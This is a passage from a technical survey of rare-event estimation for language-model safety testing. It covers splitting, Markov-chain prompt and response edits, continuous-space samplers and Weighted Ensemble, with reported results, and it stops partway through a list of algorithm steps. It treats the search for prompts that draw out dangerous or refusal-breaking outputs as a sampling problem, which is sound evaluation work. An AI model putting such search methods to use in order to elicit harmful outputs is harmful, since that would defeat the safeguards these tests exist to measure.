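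Block rewrites help when several tokens have to change together. To turn "New York" into "Los Angeles" one token at a time, the chain must pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and the likelihood test rejects both almost every time. If a rewrite replaces everything from some point to the end of the prompt, there are no later tokens for it to fit, so only the level test remains, apart from a correction for length. But the rewrite also discards all the old text from that point, including whatever had raised the score.

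### Unrelated ways to fail

All of these edits are local, which is a problem if a model fails for several unrelated reasons. One group of dangerous prompts might disguise the request as fiction, while another might hide it in an encoded string. At low levels, the chain may still be able to move between the groups through small edits. But at some level, every such path passes through ordinary prompts that score too low, so the chain cannot take it. From then on, each group contains only the descendants of particles that were already there.

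Suppose that when the chain can no longer move between fictional and encoded prompts, 99.9% of the probability above the level belongs to fictional prompts and 0.1% to encoded ones. One in 100,000 of the fictional prompts leads to the rare event, compared with one in ten of the encoded prompts. The true probability of the rare event, given that the level has been reached, is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from encoded prompts. With 1,000 independent particles, there is a 37% chance that none is encoded. Estimates from those runs will centre on about 10⁻⁵, eleven times too low, and further moves cannot correct them. Such a run shows no sign of the error, since the chain may still be accepting plenty of edits within the fictional group.

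This is called slow mixing, meaning that the chain's starting point affects its state for a very long time. Copying particles makes it worse, because a hundred copies of one fictional prompt don't increase the chance of finding an encoded one.

### Prompt edits on small transformers

Wu and Hilton ran the reference experiment on Markov chain moves over prompts. Their chain samples from a tempered distribution, which favours high scores smoothly, instead of using splitting levels. They tested three small transformers with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens on eight prompt distributions, including hexadecimal strings, random English words and Python tokens ending in a colon. The prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens whose probability of ranking first lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had about 2¹⁶ model calls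 to estimate each probability. With that many calls, direct sampling would find even the most common target less than once on average.

They compared four methods, and the first two use importance sampling.

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** changes the probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token adds, on average, to the target's logit (the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability). It then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is that estimate and T is a temperature. The estimate depends on the changed distribution and vice versa, so the program updates them in turn over 256 batches.
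- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** samples whole prompts in proportion to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. This allows for interactions, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. Each move picks a position at random and draws a replacement v with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(g_v/T), where g_v is the gradient for that token. A Metropolis–Hastings test then corrects for the gradient's errors.
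- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** does not search for prompts that cause the event. It records the model's internal activations just before the output for n random prompts and splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. Treating the two parts as independent, it combines every first part with every remainder. From 65,536 prompts it gets about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and it reports the share that would put the target first.
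- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** is a simple baseline. It fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and extrapolates.

The table gives their average results over the eight distributions. The first figure is the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. The second figure is a typical error factor, calculated from the average squared logarithmic errors they also report. A factor of 5 means estimates tend to be about five times too high or too low.

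| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 (12.7×) | 2.59 (13.7×) | 2.62 (14.0×) |
| GLD | 2.36 (11.1×) | 2.50 (11.9×) | 2.48 (12.4×) |
| QLD | 1.70 (7.1×) | 2.09 (9.2×) | 2.16 (9.3×) |
| ITGIS | 1.37 (4.4×) | 1.70 (6.0×) | 1.92 (7.5×) |
| MHIS | 1.55 (6.1×) | 1.65 (5.9×) | 1.48 (5.3×) |

MHIS was the only method that didn't get worse as the models grew from one layer to four. Wu and Hilton think this is because linear approximations fit larger models less well. The largest difference was on a prompt pattern of the form "A for …, R for …", where the answer depends on matching letters across the prompt. There MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On random Spanish tokens, ITGIS did better, with 1.66 against 2.19.

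These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. The raw estimates were often zero, so before scoring them, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using a curve fitted to the other target tokens, whose true probabilities they knew. A tester estimating a single unknown probability has no such tokens to fit a curve to. MHIS also had 50% more calls than the nominal budget, because it discards the first third of its samples while the chain settles.

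The prompts were also unusually easy to edit because every token was independent of the others. Changing one token never made the rest less likely, so the product over later tokens was always 1. On natural prompts, some of the same moves would be rejected for making later tokens less likely, which could not happen in this experiment. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that independence was convenient for MHIS and suggest drawing prompts from a separate generative model in future work.

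To turn MHIS into splitting, one could score each prompt by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, with the event at zero, and raise the level towards zero in steps. The gradient-based moves would then need to change. They work well with the tempered target because the moves and the target both contain a factor of the form exp(score/T). If the score were exactly linear in the tokens, these factors would cancel and the chain would accept every move. The target for a hard level has no such factor, so an edit that raises the score by 3T would pass the likelihood test only about 5% of the time (e^(−3)). A more sensible move would use the gradient to predict which replacements stay above the level, then choose among those according to p.

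Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In a post about the experiment, ARC says that Webb and colleagues' multilevel splitting could be adapted to this setting, but that it would still have to find prompts that cause the event. For some models that search is hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, for example, no one can find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. This is why ARC is more interested in methods like QLD, even though QLD did worse here than the two search methods. Giving QLD more samples helped only up to a point, and its best results were still worse than theirs, which suggests that its independence assumption was wrong for these models.

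### Regrowing a response

Responses are easier to change than prompts because the model that defines their probabilities can also write the replacement text. The program keeps the beginning of the current response and lets the model write a new ending. Physicists use this move in transition path sampling, a method for studying rare paths of physical systems.

Fix the prompt, and let y be a response of |y| tokens, counting the marker that ends it. The program picks a cut c uniformly from 0 to |y| − 1, keeps the first c tokens, and samples the rest from the model until a new end marker appears. For a given cut, the probability of proposing y′ is

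(1/|y|) · p(y′_{>c} | y_{≤c}),

and the probability of proposing y from y′ at the same cut is

(1/|y′|) · p(y_{>c} | y_{≤c}).

The two responses share their first c tokens, so the ratio of their probabilities under the model is p(y′_{>c} | y_{≤c}) / p(y_{>c} | y_{≤c}). When we put these terms into the acceptance rule, every model probability cancels:

A(y → y′) = 1{S(y′) ≥ L} · min(1, |y|/|y′|).

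The length ratio remains because the program is less likely to pick any particular cut in a longer response. If a 100-token response regrows to 400 tokens, the program should accept the new response a quarter of the time. Without this correction, the chain would over-represent responses in proportion to their length, so a 400-token response would turn up four times too often relative to a 100-token one. If the judge tends to score longer responses higher, the estimate would then be too high.

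Dorman and colleagues derive the same ratio for a smoothly tilted target instead of a hard level. They point out that the method needs only the model's completions, not its weights or token probabilities, so outsiders could run it through an ordinary programming interface that lets them supply the start of a response. The cancellation holds for any temperature or other decoding setting, provided the program regrows text with the same settings that define the probability.

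It also matters where the program can cut the text. In Dorman and colleagues' version, the program always keeps at least the first token, so that token never changes within a chain. This did little harm in their experiment, where the prompt stopped partway through the word "rhinoceros". In a safety test, however, the first token may determine whether the model refuses, so the program must be able to cut before it.

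### How fast does regrowth mix?

The probability that a regrown response passes the level test depends on the prefix it keeps. A late cut keeps most of what raised the score, so the new response often passes but differs little from the old one, while an early cut changes much more and usually fails. Dorman and colleagues found that, because early cuts usually fail, their samples were likely to stay strongly correlated near the beginning.

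Suppose the first token of a 200-token response commits it to one way of reaching a level, and one fresh response in 10,000 reaches that level. To switch to a different way, the program must cut before the first token, which happens once in 200 moves, and the fresh response must then reach the level. This succeeds at most once in two million moves on average. A cut before the first token is direct sampling, so regrowth has no advantage over it on that step.

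Recent work on reasoning gives some evidence of how these chains behave on larger models. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use the same keep-the-beginning move to sample responses in proportion to p(y)^α, with α = 4, which favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Because this target differs from p, the model probabilities don't cancel, so the acceptance rule has to include them. Karan and Du warn that the number of moves needed can grow exponentially in a space as large as the set of long texts. To reduce this risk, they extend the response in blocks of 192 tokens and run the chain after adding each block.

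With this sampler, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten moves per block, but it can level off while the chain is still confined to one style of solution, so the plateau doesn't show that ten moves are enough for the chain to mix.

A later comparison suggests that the chain had not mixed. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept the target and changed only where the program cuts. They argue that a solution contains a few important decisions, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, followed by many tokens that carry them out. If a decision comes at position t in a response of length ℓ, a uniform cut falls early enough to revisit it with probability of only about t/ℓ. Their program cuts more often where the model's uncertainty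 about the next token has just jumped, and it was more accurate than uniform cuts across several models and benchmarks. If both samplers had reached their common target, their accuracies would have matched apart from noise, so at least one of them had not reached it. Zhou and colleagues also prove, for a simplified tree of decisions, that their method's mixing time grows with the number of decisions, while the mixing time with uniform cuts can grow with the number of tokens.

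The same idea carries over to levels. If the program cuts response y at position c with probability λ(c; y), the acceptance rule becomes

A(y → y′) = 1{S(y′) ≥ L} · min(1, λ(c; y′)/λ(c; y)).

Uniform cuts give back the length ratio. If λ doesn't depend on the response at all, the correction disappears.

Uncertainty may be a poor guide to where to cut for rare behaviour, though. Suppose that a safety-trained model begins a refusal with probability 0.999. Its uncertainty at that token, measured as entropy, is about 0.008, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, so the program would almost never cut at the decision that matters most. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) has a similar weakness for this purpose, since it skips blocks of text in which the model is nearly certain. It also proposes several candidates per move, which could help at a level where most candidates fail, but each move then takes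 more compute.

Markov chains may also be a slow way to sample responses. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses the same p(y)^α target but extends a weighted population of responses token by token. It reports accuracy similar to that of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler at 7 to 40 times the speed. These reasoning experiments are only indirect evidence about splitting, because none of them estimates a rare probability and their target favours likely text, while a high level may require unlikely text.

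### When the prompt and response both vary

For the joint probability, each particle is a prompt x together with a response y. Write m(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The target is then

π(x, y) ∝ p(x) · m(y | x) · 1{S(x, y) ≥ L}.

Regrowing the response with the prompt fixed works as before. Changing the prompt is harder because it requires a rule for what to do with the old response.

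If the program changes the prompt from x to x′ but keeps the whole response y, the likelihood test gains a factor m(y | x′)/m(y | x), the probability of the response under the new prompt divided by its probability under the old one. If each token's probability falls by 2%, this factor is about 0.018 for a 200-token response. If the program instead draws a fresh response from the model, the response probabilities cancel. But the fresh response keeps nothing from the old one, so it will rarely reach a high level.

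A compromise is to keep the first c tokens of the response and regrow the rest under the new prompt. With c chosen uniformly as before, the acceptance probability is

A = 1{S(x′, y′) ≥ L} · min(1, [p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x))] × [m(y_{≤c} | x′) / m(y_{≤c} | x)] × |y|/|y′|).

A small c makes the likelihood test easier to pass and the level test harder, and a large c does the opposite. A program could alternate between this move and plain regrowth, since both preserve the target distribution. Greedy decoding doesn't allow this choice, because each new prompt determines its response.

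### Transition path sampling on TinyStories

Dorman and colleagues have run the most complete test of regrowth for estimating rare probabilities. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued the same story about a rhinoceros. They studied the completion's log-probability and its automated readability index (ARI), which is calculated from characters per word and words per sentence. An ARI of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. A high ARI is a harmless example of unwanted behaviour in a model that should write for small children.

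Instead of levels, they used exponential tilting, which samples from

p_λ(y) = p(y) · e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where φ is the score, λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) is an unknown constant. A negative λ favours high scores. Because all completions have the same length, the program accepts a regrown one with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ(y′) − φ(y)))). Each chain went through ten values of λ, from weak to strong, with 40,000 moves at each. With ten chains in each direction, this came to about eight million completions per score.

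They then used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) to combine the samples from all the tilts. MBAR treats the pooled samples as one mixture and gives each completion the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ_j [α_j · e^(−λ_j φ(y)) / Z_j],

where α_j is the share of samples that came from tilt j. The probability of an event is the average of w(y) over the pool, counting completions without the event as zero. The constants Z_j are unknown, but each one must equal the pooled average of w(y) · e^(−λ_j φ(y)), so the program adjusts them until all these equations hold. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores.

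For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly, using about the same number of generated tokens. One sighting in that sample corresponds to a frequency of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so direct sampling gives little information about anything rarer. They report that their method reached densities "orders of magnitude smaller", and they plot the lowest ones. Tests on four other prompts gave similar results, except that in one case the method reached no further into the low-ARI tail than direct sampling did.

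They calculated 96% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole chains and recomputing the result. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling. But halving the chain length changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full value, so the shorter chains must have put those probabilities either close to zero or at about double the full-length estimates. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude and that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

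Even that may be optimistic, because resampling ten chains cannot reveal a kind of completion that none of them found. They also discarded results for any tilt where the chains' results differed too much, but chains that all get stuck in the same place will give similar results. Chains with a strong tilt towards high ARI often got stuck in endless repetition, such as a character's name followed by "rururu" for the rest of the text. This counts as one enormous word, so its ARI is very high, and each further "ru" is quite likely under the model. Capping the ARI at 15 helped the chains move but did not solve the problem.

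### Replacing tilts with levels

To turn this experiment into splitting, one would replace each tilt with a level on φ and use regrowth to refresh the copies. Since all completions have the same length, the program would accept every regrown completion that stays at or above the level. The product of the recorded fractions would give the probability directly, without solving for the constants Z_j or using MBAR. Overlap would no longer be a separate concern, because the program places each level where a tenth of the current population reaches it.

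Levels would also ease one cause of sticking. A chain at ARI 15 accepts a candidate at 12 only 5% of the time under a tilt of strength 1 towards high ARI, but always accepts it under a hard level at 12. However, a tilted chain can occasionally pass through low-scoring text to reach a different kind of high-scoring text, which a hard level prevents. Neither approach works if the score is only a yes or a no. In that case, Dorman and colleagues recommend guiding the chain with a smoother substitute, such as a count of suspicious words.

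They also suggest parallel tempering, in which several chains run at different tilts and sometimes swap texts. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) applies this to language models, with one chain exploring freely while another concentrates on likely text. With levels instead of tilts, two chains can swap texts whenever the lower chain's text also reaches the higher level. If a tenth of the probability at one level lies in the next, about one in ten attempted swaps between them would succeed. A text stuck in one group of failures could then move down to a level where the chain can still cross between groups, and a text from another group could take its place. This helps only if at least one level is low enough for ordinary moves to cross between groups.

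## Can text be replaced by a continuous space?

Several methods avoid editing text by making each particle a vector in a continuous space. The program either decodes the vector into text or uses it in place of text. Small random steps are easy to take in such a space, so splitting can run much as it does on an engineering problem. However, the resulting estimate is a probability under some distribution over vectors, which may differ from the probability the tester wants. *SCARCE* also uses learned vectors, but to define the levels.

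### Turning a random vector into a prompt

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, builds each prompt from a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers. It also needs a second language model, the surrogate, but only for its tokens and their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). For each of the prompt's 40 positions, the program computes a point in the embedding space,

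e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, Q carries the 200 numbers into the much larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a rotation for position ℓ. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed. Without the rotations, all 40 positions would get the same token. The program joins the tokens into text and sends it to the model under test, so it needs no access to that model's weights.

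The vectors z that give a particular sequence of tokens form a region with flat sides, and the sequence's probability is the normal distribution's mass in that region. The prompt distribution is therefore explicit and reproducible. With greedy decoding, splitting on z estimates the greedy probability under that distribution.

The prompts are strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. This may be partly because the projection shrinks the spread of the points. On average, it keeps a fraction D/E of the embeddings' variance, where D is the length of z and E is the embedding dimension. With E = 4,096, that is about 5%, so the points cluster near the average embedding, and the tokens closest to it probably appear too often. Eshra and colleagues give a scaling factor that would undo the shrinkage but don't use it in their experiments.

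The splitting method is subset simulation with 1,000 particles. At each level, the program keeps the best 100 and starts a Markov chain of nine moves from each. In one move, it shifts every component of z by a random amount between −w and w, and accepts each shift separately with probability min(1, exp(−(z′² − z²)/2)), which keeps that component normally distributed. It then decodes the new vector, obtains a response, and keeps the vector only if the response reaches the level. Testing the components separately allows larger steps, since a single test on 200 large shifts would nearly always reject them.

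Each level takes 900 new responses, with nine moves per chain. Webb and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 moves per chain on small networks, but every move here requires a full response, which may run to 20,000 tokens.

### What the RARETRAP estimates mean

Eshra and colleagues measured how often models give over-long or repetitive responses. A response counts as over-long if it reaches 20,000 tokens. For repetition, they calculated the share of runs that are distinct, separately for runs of two, three and four tokens, and multiplied the three shares. A response counts as repetitive if the product is at most 0.01. They tested ten open-weight models for both behaviours, with two surrogates for each model, which gave 40 estimates. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for over-long responses. The table shows some of the results.

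| Model | Surrogate | Behaviour | Estimate | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | Over-long | 1.0 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Over-long | 0.16 | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-0.6B | Repetitive | 0.050 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Repetitive | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-14B | Itself | Repetitive | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | Over-long | 0.013 | 1,900 |
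| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | Qwen3-0.6B | Over-long | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |

Eshra and colleagues say that the method can compute these probabilities with "as few as 200 evaluations". The runs that stopped at 200 did no splitting, because the program first draws 200 prompts and, if at least 20 of them show the behaviour, reports that fraction and stops. This happened for 16 of the 40 open-weight estimates. If exactly 20 prompts show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.10, with a relative error of about 21% and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.15. That is adequate for a common behaviour, but 200 prompts would have only a 2% chance of showing a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴ even once.

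The other 24 estimates took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses. Only two of the 40 estimates are below one in a thousand, so splitting could save little computation. For Mistral-7B, at a probability of 0.019, direct sampling with the same 1,900 responses would have given a relative error of about 16%, compared with 12% for splitting under ideal conditions. The advantage is larger at a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, where 3,700 direct samples would give an error of about 81% and ideal splitting about 17%.

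The real errors are probably larger than the ideal ones. Eshra and colleagues reran four configurations with a higher length limit. A response that reaches 32,768 tokens has already passed 20,000, so raising the limit cannot raise the probability. Yet the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 3.9 × 10⁻³ to 7.6 × 10⁻³, and the one for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 9.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.5 × 10⁻² when the limit went up to 100,000. With ideal errors of about 14%, a near doubling would be very unlikely. The estimates may have risen because the random matrices changed between runs, which would change the prompt distribution. Otherwise, a single run can be considerably less accurate than the ideal calculation suggests.

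Eshra and colleagues also compared RARETRAP with direct Monte Carlo in four configurations, running it five times in each. The average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four, and most of the individual runs did too. This is good evidence against a large bias at the probabilities they tested, and they claim accuracy only for that range. But the main results appear to come from single runs, which have larger errors than an average of five.

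GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default sampling rather than greedy decoding, so the same prompt could give different responses. If the program keeps the first score it recorded for each particle, it estimates the joint probability. These two models' results therefore measure something different from the open-weight models' results. Nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit used all of it on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

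Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures do not estimate prevalence in deployment, and their data support the warning. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would be an unusually high rate for ordinary users. Changing the surrogate lowered the repetition estimate for Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of 56. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 80 surrogate tokens lowered the over-long estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.010 to 8.6 × 10⁻⁴.

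A fixed surrogate gives every model the same prompts, which makes comparisons repeatable, but the size of the difference between two models still depends on which surrogate is used. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning is about 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce repetitive text when the surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B, and seven times as likely when it is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu run splitting without generating any text. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works on the model's activation just before the output, which is a vector of 512 numbers. A normalisation step and one matrix multiplication convert this vector into a logit for every token. They use Wu and Hilton's test, in which a chosen token ranks first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the same one-, two- and four-layer transformers.

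The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, with the event at zero, and it changes continuously with the activation. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the activations. Transform them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1, which is called whitening.
2. Choose a distribution to represent the activations, called the prior. Here each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal.
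3. Start 2,000 particles from recorded activations. At each level, keep the best 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Refresh the copies with 900 Langevin moves each.

A Langevin move proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where u is the whitened activation, π is the prior, h is the step size and ξ is normal random noise. The program rejects u′ if it falls below the level and otherwise applies a Metropolis–Hastings test. The gradient is that of the prior, so it pulls candidates back towards typical activations, while the rising levels move the population towards the event. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

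Only the first fraction comes from activations that real prompts produced. After that, the moves sample from the prior, so the product is essentially the probability that an activation drawn from the prior would make the target token rank first. This differs from the greedy probability if the prior is wrong in the tails or if the sampler reaches activations that no prompt can produce. The method could even return a positive estimate for a token whose true probability is zero because no prompt can make it rank first.

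The tails of the prior can change the estimated probability by orders of magnitude. Suppose a token ranks first only when one whitened coordinate exceeds 5. The probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under a normal prior, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ under a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom, and 2.1 × 10⁻³ with five. The 65,536 recorded activations are too few to show which distribution is right at probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

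Parulekar and Liu tested this effect with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal prompts, using the two-layer model. With a normal prior, the estimates for 92% of the tokens were at least a thousand times too low. With a Student-t prior, this fell to 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and none at three. It was also none with a version of the five-degree prior that let several coordinates be extreme together. On two other prompt distributions, the choice of prior made little difference, so the right prior for one set of prompts may not suit another.

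The Markov chain seems to work well in this space. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the chain accepted about 57% of candidates, as intended, and scores became nearly independent within 9 to 13 moves. Repeated runs typically agreed to within a factor of about 1.3. But the errors varied across tokens by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and prompts. Repeating a run therefore cannot reveal a bad prior, because every run uses the same prior.

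### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, and with QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations. Instead of adjusting the raw estimates with a fitted curve, as Wu and Hilton did, they score them directly with a new loss, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p̂, it is

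q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. If ε is negligible and α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate or underestimate gives a loss of about 3.0. At α = 2, the loss becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, which penalises underestimates more heavily. An optional weight gives rarer events more influence on the average.

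The table shows the average losses over the eight prompt distributions, without this extra weight. Lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

MHIS had the lowest loss on the four-layer model in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but here it does far worse than QLD, mainly because its many zero estimates now count in full. The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on ε. With the value used at α = 1.5, it is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The scores for ITGIS and MHIS therefore largely reflect how often they returned zero, and for which tokens.

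GA-AMLS does better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, except on the two-layer model, where the hexadecimal prompts bring the two methods to a near tie. GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 on those prompts and QLD had 66. Without them, the two-layer averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester who fears missing a danger might prefer QLD for that reason, but the bias is unintended and has no guaranteed size.

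Errors in the reference probabilities also affect the comparison, since the rarest targets appeared only a few times in the reference runs. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. For targets with 50 to 200 appearances (probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸), GA-AMLS beat QLD on all three models.

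GA-AMLS also takes far more computation than QLD, at 408 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model compared with 1.3 seconds. Judging by Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate uses as much arithmetic as about 7.6 million direct runs of the model. Those runs would produce a token with probability 10⁻⁵ about 76 times, giving a relative error of 11%. The same runs would cover all 256 target tokens, whereas GA-AMLS has to start again for each one. For all 256 targets, GA-AMLS uses nearly half as much arithmetic as the 2³² runs that supplied the reference values. GA-AMLS should compare better with direct sampling on larger models, because it recomputes only the final step while direct sampling runs every layer.

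### Using the sampler's random numbers

A third continuous input is the random numbers a program uses to sample text. To choose a token, the program can lay the next-token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a uniform random number, and pick the token whose interval contains it. If we store one number for each position, the prompt and the stored numbers determine the response. Drawing independent uniform numbers reproduces the model's distribution exactly, so splitting over these numbers would estimate the probability of the behaviour for a fixed prompt, without a surrogate or a fitted prior.

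Existing work uses such numbers for other purposes. *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) uses them to generate varied responses in parallel, and *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) spreads them more evenly than chance would. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats a model's text as a fixed function of random noise. The use of these numbers for splitting described below is hypothetical, and these papers do not test it.

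The Markov chain moves would be simple. The program would nudge each stored number up or down at random, reflect it back if it passes 0 or 1, and keep the new set if the response still reaches the level. It would not need a likelihood test, because all sets of numbers are equally likely. It also would not need the length correction from regrowth, because it would store enough numbers for the longest allowed response and ignore any left over after the end marker.

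But a tiny nudge can change the whole response. Suppose the model starts with "No" if the first number is below 0.62 and with "Yes" otherwise. The program moves that number from 0.6199 to 0.6201 and leaves the others alone:

| Position | Stored number | Token before | Token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6199, then 0.6201 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.35 | one | but |
| 3 | 0.80 | knows | rarely |

The second number is still 0.35, but the model's probabilities after "Yes" differ from those after "No", so the same number now selects a different token. Every later token can change in the same way.

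Smaller steps make such changes rarer but don't make them smaller. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and each position has one boundary between two likely tokens. If the program nudges every number by up to 0.02, each token has about a 1% chance of flipping, so there is an 87% chance that at least one does. With nudges of up to 0.001, about nine moves in ten leave the response unchanged. The rest still rewrite it from the first flipped token onwards, much like regrowing a response from a random cut.

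*Arithmetic Sampling* uses a single number for the whole text. Each possible text has its own interval, whose length is its probability, and texts with the same beginning lie next to each other. If a typical token has probability one half, changing the number by one millionth usually keeps about the first 20 tokens and changes the rest. The step size therefore roughly determines where the text is cut. But if the number is near the edge of the interval shared by all texts with the same first token, the same step can change that token.

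Stored noise might be more useful for the joint probability, where the prompt has to change as well. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) samples each token by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit and taking the highest total. It records the noise, changes the input and replays the same noise. A splitting move that did this would not need to test how likely the old response is under the new prompt. The new response might also resemble the old one, because another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's (*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, 2024). It is an open question whether the new response would keep enough of the old one to stay above a high level.

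### Plateaus in a continuous space

The score remains discontinuous even in a continuous space, because all the vectors that decode to the same text get the same score and form a plateau. In RARETRAP, these plateaus are flat-sided regions. With stored random numbers, they are sets of numbers that select the same tokens. Different texts can also have the same score, for example when the score is length and two responses are equally long.

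Eshra and colleagues ran into this problem when they shortened the vector z from 200 numbers to 100 for Qwen3-14B, with the model as its own surrogate. The levels for response length were 275, 275, 312, 569, 626 and 20,003 tokens. For the level to stay at 275, roughly nine-tenths of the second population must have had responses of exactly 275 tokens. The program would still multiply by 0.1 for that level, even though every particle had already reached it. With five such factors, its formula could not give an estimate above 10⁻⁵. They report no estimate for this run, which used 5,500 responses. The estimates with vectors of 200 and 400 numbers were 3.3 × 10⁻³ and 1.3 × 10⁻², but for different prompt distributions. The repetition run with 100 numbers stalled twice. They acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that the program does not correct for them.

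The levels also jumped sharply in the 200-number run, from 440 to 645 tokens and then to 20,000, because a response that fails to stop tends to continue to whatever limit applies. The last step was easy only because about a third of the particles above 645 tokens reached the limit.

Parulekar and Liu avoid plateaus because their event depends on the logits for a single token, before the program selects any text. To measure a behaviour that unfolds over a whole response, the program must select a token at each position and feed it back into the model, and each selection can make the score jump.

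## How does splitting work while a response is being generated?

A program can estimate the probability of a rare event for a fixed prompt by splitting partly written responses. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses them partway, and copies the ones that look most likely to end in the event. The unmodified model then finishes them all, and its random sampling makes the copies diverge.

Liu and colleagues ran the main test of this idea on language models, using a method called Weighted Ensemble. They adapted it from a technique Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind, and as far as they know, they are the first to use it for rare events in text generation.

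### Sharing weight among the copies

Every particle in Weighted Ensemble carries a weight, which is the share of the total probability that it represents. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Start N particles as empty responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every particle to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens into the response. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the prefixes into bins, using a guiding score or some other grouping, so that prefixes with similar prospects share a bin.
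4. Divide the N places in the next population among the occupied bins. Liu and colleagues give each bin about the same number.
5. Fill each place by drawing a prefix from the bin, with probability proportional to its weight. The program can draw the same prefix several times or never. Each copy gets the bin's total weight divided by the bin's number of places.
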